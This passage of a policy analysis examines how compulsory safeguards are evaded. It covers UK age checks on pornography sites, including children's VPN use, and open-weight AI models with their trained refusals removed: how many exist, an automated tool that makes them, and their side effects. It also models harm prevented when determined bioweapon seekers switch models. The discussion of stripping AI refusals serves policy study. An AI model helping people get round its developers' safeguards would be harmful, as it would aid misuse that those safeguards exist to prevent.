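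By June 2026, the ten most popular pornography sites in Britain all had age checks, as did 64 of the top 100, and another ten of the top 100 blocked all British visitors. But Ofcom estimates that the top 100 make up only about 0.5% of the adult sites the law probably covers, and a quarter or fewer of the less visited sites it examined had checks.

People can avoid an age check by using a VPN, software that hides their location, or by finding a site that doesn't ask. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reports that visits to popular sites fell sharply as soon as enforcement began, while VPN use surged. The surge doesn't show that the policy failed, because many adults would rather not show their face or ID to a pornography site, and children are no less protected when an adult avoids the check.

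Few children say they evade age checks, though some probably don't admit it. Ofcom found that 5% had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports another Ofcom survey, in which 16% of children believed they could bypass an age gate and 5% said they had.

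Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) used software on children's phones, tablets and computers to track their activity instead of relying on their memory. It followed 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 54 of them visited a pornography site. About half of the 54 visited only sites with age checks, while 26 visited at least one site without a check.

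If the children who met only age checks would otherwise have got in, the checks roughly halved the number who reached pornography. That assumption favours the checks, because some of these children may have opened a site by accident and others may have got past the check. The study can also miss VPN use, because turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switches off the tracking.

Nobody has a reliable comparison with the period before the law, because Ofcom changed its methods between its two rounds of tracking. Five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced age checks between the rounds, fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy went from spending 26 minutes in a month on one site to spending an hour across 25. He spent nearly half of that hour on one site without an age check. A compulsory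 safeguard can evidently push a persistent child towards the least regulated sites.

Age checks seem to have achieved less outside pornography. Ofcom found no change in the proportion of children who encounter harmful content on social media. It has serious doubts about platforms that infer a user's age from behaviour, and suspects that some have failed to identify large numbers of children. In December 2025, about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds used dating services that were supposed to keep them out.

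No comparable figures for chatbots seem to be public. The experience with social media is a reason for OpenAI to publish how many teenagers ChatGPT's age estimates miss, though it doesn't prove that the estimates miss many.

These age checks also burden adults. On average, the services judged 58% of the people who completed a check to be old enough. The rest included children and presumably some adults who looked young, but Ofcom could not say how many would have passed a different check. Some services offer people who fail only another try at the same method, and only six services could say how many appeals had succeeded. People who can't decline a safeguard have a particularly strong claim to a working appeal.

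The British government plans to bar under-16s from some social media starting in spring 2027. This would give researchers a chance to measure the effects better, by tracking the same children with the same method before and after the ban and including their use of chatbots.

### Models with their refusals removed

Adults who want an AI model without refusals can find one, much as they can find a site without an age check. People modify open-weight models to remove the refusals that developers trained into them, then publish the modified versions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies in formats that run more easily on ordinary computers.

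The supply of these models is hard to reduce because if Hugging Face deletes one, other people's copies stay available under different accounts and on other sites. The models have also become easier to produce. After an automated tool appeared in late 2025, the number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

These figures are counts of files, not people, so they don't show how many users have left safeguarded models. Projects that use the modified models are slightly better evidence of demand. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them on the code-sharing site GitHub and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. The others could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. New projects began to multiply in mid-2025, before the surge in supply and at about the time the models became easier to install, so convenience seems to matter even to people who choose a model without refusals.

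Removing refusals appears to leave most of a model's ability intact, but it can change the model's judgement. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared modified and unmodified versions of two open-weight models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Each version predicted whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Fafuła chose this task because the answer is close to random and the original models never refused the task, so any difference between versions was a side effect of removing refusals.

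The modified Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the modified Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words expressing uncertainty than before when asked to criticise their own decisions. Qwen still followed instructions as well as the original, and Gemma nearly as well. None of the versions showed any skill at investing.

Fafuła tested one unusual task with two modified models from the same source, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. The results suggest that people who switch to such a model lose some reliability, which they may not notice, but little basic competence, so the loss isn't much of a deterrent. Jailbreaks don't alter a model's parameters, so they could affect quality quite differently, and researchers need to measure their effect separately.

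The choice of model may reduce quality more. About 41% of the models that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop but far less capable than the strongest commercial models. Switching to one of these barely affects someone who needs only a rude joke, but it may remove most of what made AI useful to someone who needs expert help with a difficult experiment.

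### When partial evasion matters

A compulsory safeguard can be worthwhile even if many people evade it, provided most of the harm would otherwise come from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 children would each open harmful material 10 times a month, or 10,000 times in all. An age check turns away 900 of them. The other 100 get round it, and each then opens twice as much as before, like the boy who spent twice as long on pornography sites. The total still falls by 80%, to 100 × 20 = 2,000, even though the check makes things worse for one child in ten.

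Small obstacles can have large effects because many people don't want the forbidden thing enough to work for it. The seat-belt interlock, for example, roughly doubled belt use even though many drivers bypassed it.

The result is very different when a few people cause most of the harm. Suppose that 100 people ask a model for help with a biological weapon. Ninety-five are curious or reckless and give up when it refuses. The other five are skilled and determined, account for 90% of the expected harm, and move to an open-weight model. The safeguard has stopped 95% of the people, but how much harm it has prevented depends on how useful the other model is to the remaining five. If their chance of success is proportional to the help they get, the results are:

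| Help from the open-weight model, compared with the safeguarded one | Share of expected harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10% |
| Half | 55% |
| None | 100% |

In the top row, the safeguard blocks legitimate biologists and achieves very little, so the argument for fitting safeguards to users is strong. In the bottom row, all five evade the safeguard, but it still works perfectly because they gain nothing by leaving. The bypass rate is the same in every row, so for this kind of misuse, a provider learns more by testing what the alternatives can do than by counting the users who leave.

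A safeguard that prevented only 10% of the harm might still pass Herley's test if the harm were an epidemic, but the provider shouldn't imply that it stops nearly all dangerous users.

Age checks may belong partly in this second category. In Ofcom's tracking study, one child spent more time on pornography sites than all the other children combined. Excluding that child, a tenth of the children who visited the sites accounted for 78% of the time spent there. A check that deterred every child except that tenth would leave most of the harm in place if harm increases with time spent, but it would be very effective if a brief first exposure causes much of the harm.

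### Rules that apply to every provider

When only one provider imposes a safeguard, users can avoid it by switching to a competitor. A rule that covers all providers removes that option. Suppose one provider acts alone, and of the people it wants to stop, 40% switch to a rival and 5% run an open-weight model themselves. Under a common rule, the 40% would have to give up or learn to run their own model. If a quarter of them ran their own, total evasion would fall from 45% to 15%.

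A common rule also protects providers that comply from losing business to those that don't, but incomplete enforcement weakens that protection. In Britain, Ofcom concluded that age checks were not prohibitively expensive for pornography sites, but many sites that introduced them lost visitors and advertising revenue, while some sites without checks became more popular. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 sites with checks has gradually fallen because sites without them have moved up the ranking.

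Regulators can't easily pursue every small or foreign website, so Ofcom is also looking at the services that lead people to them. Of the children in the tracking study who visited pornography sites, 62% arrived directly from a search engine at least once. In May 2026, a third of Google's first-page results for general pornography searches led to sites with no protections, as did 54% of Bing's in June. Both companies have agreed to explore solutions with Ofcom.

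Governments could similarly ask sites that host AI models to make versions without refusals harder to find or install. This wouldn't eliminate those versions, but the growth in projects after installation became easier suggests it could discourage casual use. If the rule extended to open-weight models in general, it could also hurt legitimate users such as Hugging Face's responders, who turned to the open-weight model GLM 5.2 when commercial models blocked their work.

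Models from abroad also limit what national rules can achieve. 10a Labs traced 38% of the modified models and copies to Chinese originals and 57% to Western ones. American and European rules on releasing model weights could therefore have affected much of the past supply, though no rule can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Such rules would affect less of the future supply, because the Chinese share of new releases rose from 1% in early 2024 to about half from mid-2025.

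A badly drawn rule that applies to every provider could drive more legitimate users out of supervised services than one company's badly drawn policy. A vaccine researcher wrongly blocked by one provider's classifier can try another company, but if every provider has to block the same request, the researcher's remaining options are verified access, an appeal or an open-weight model.

Common rules are therefore best suited to narrow categories of help that could cause severe harm to other people and that only the strongest commercial models can provide. Open-weight models keep improving, so they will eventually be able to provide this help too. Lawmakers could require regular tests of freely available models, and remove a restriction once attackers can get the same help from those models.
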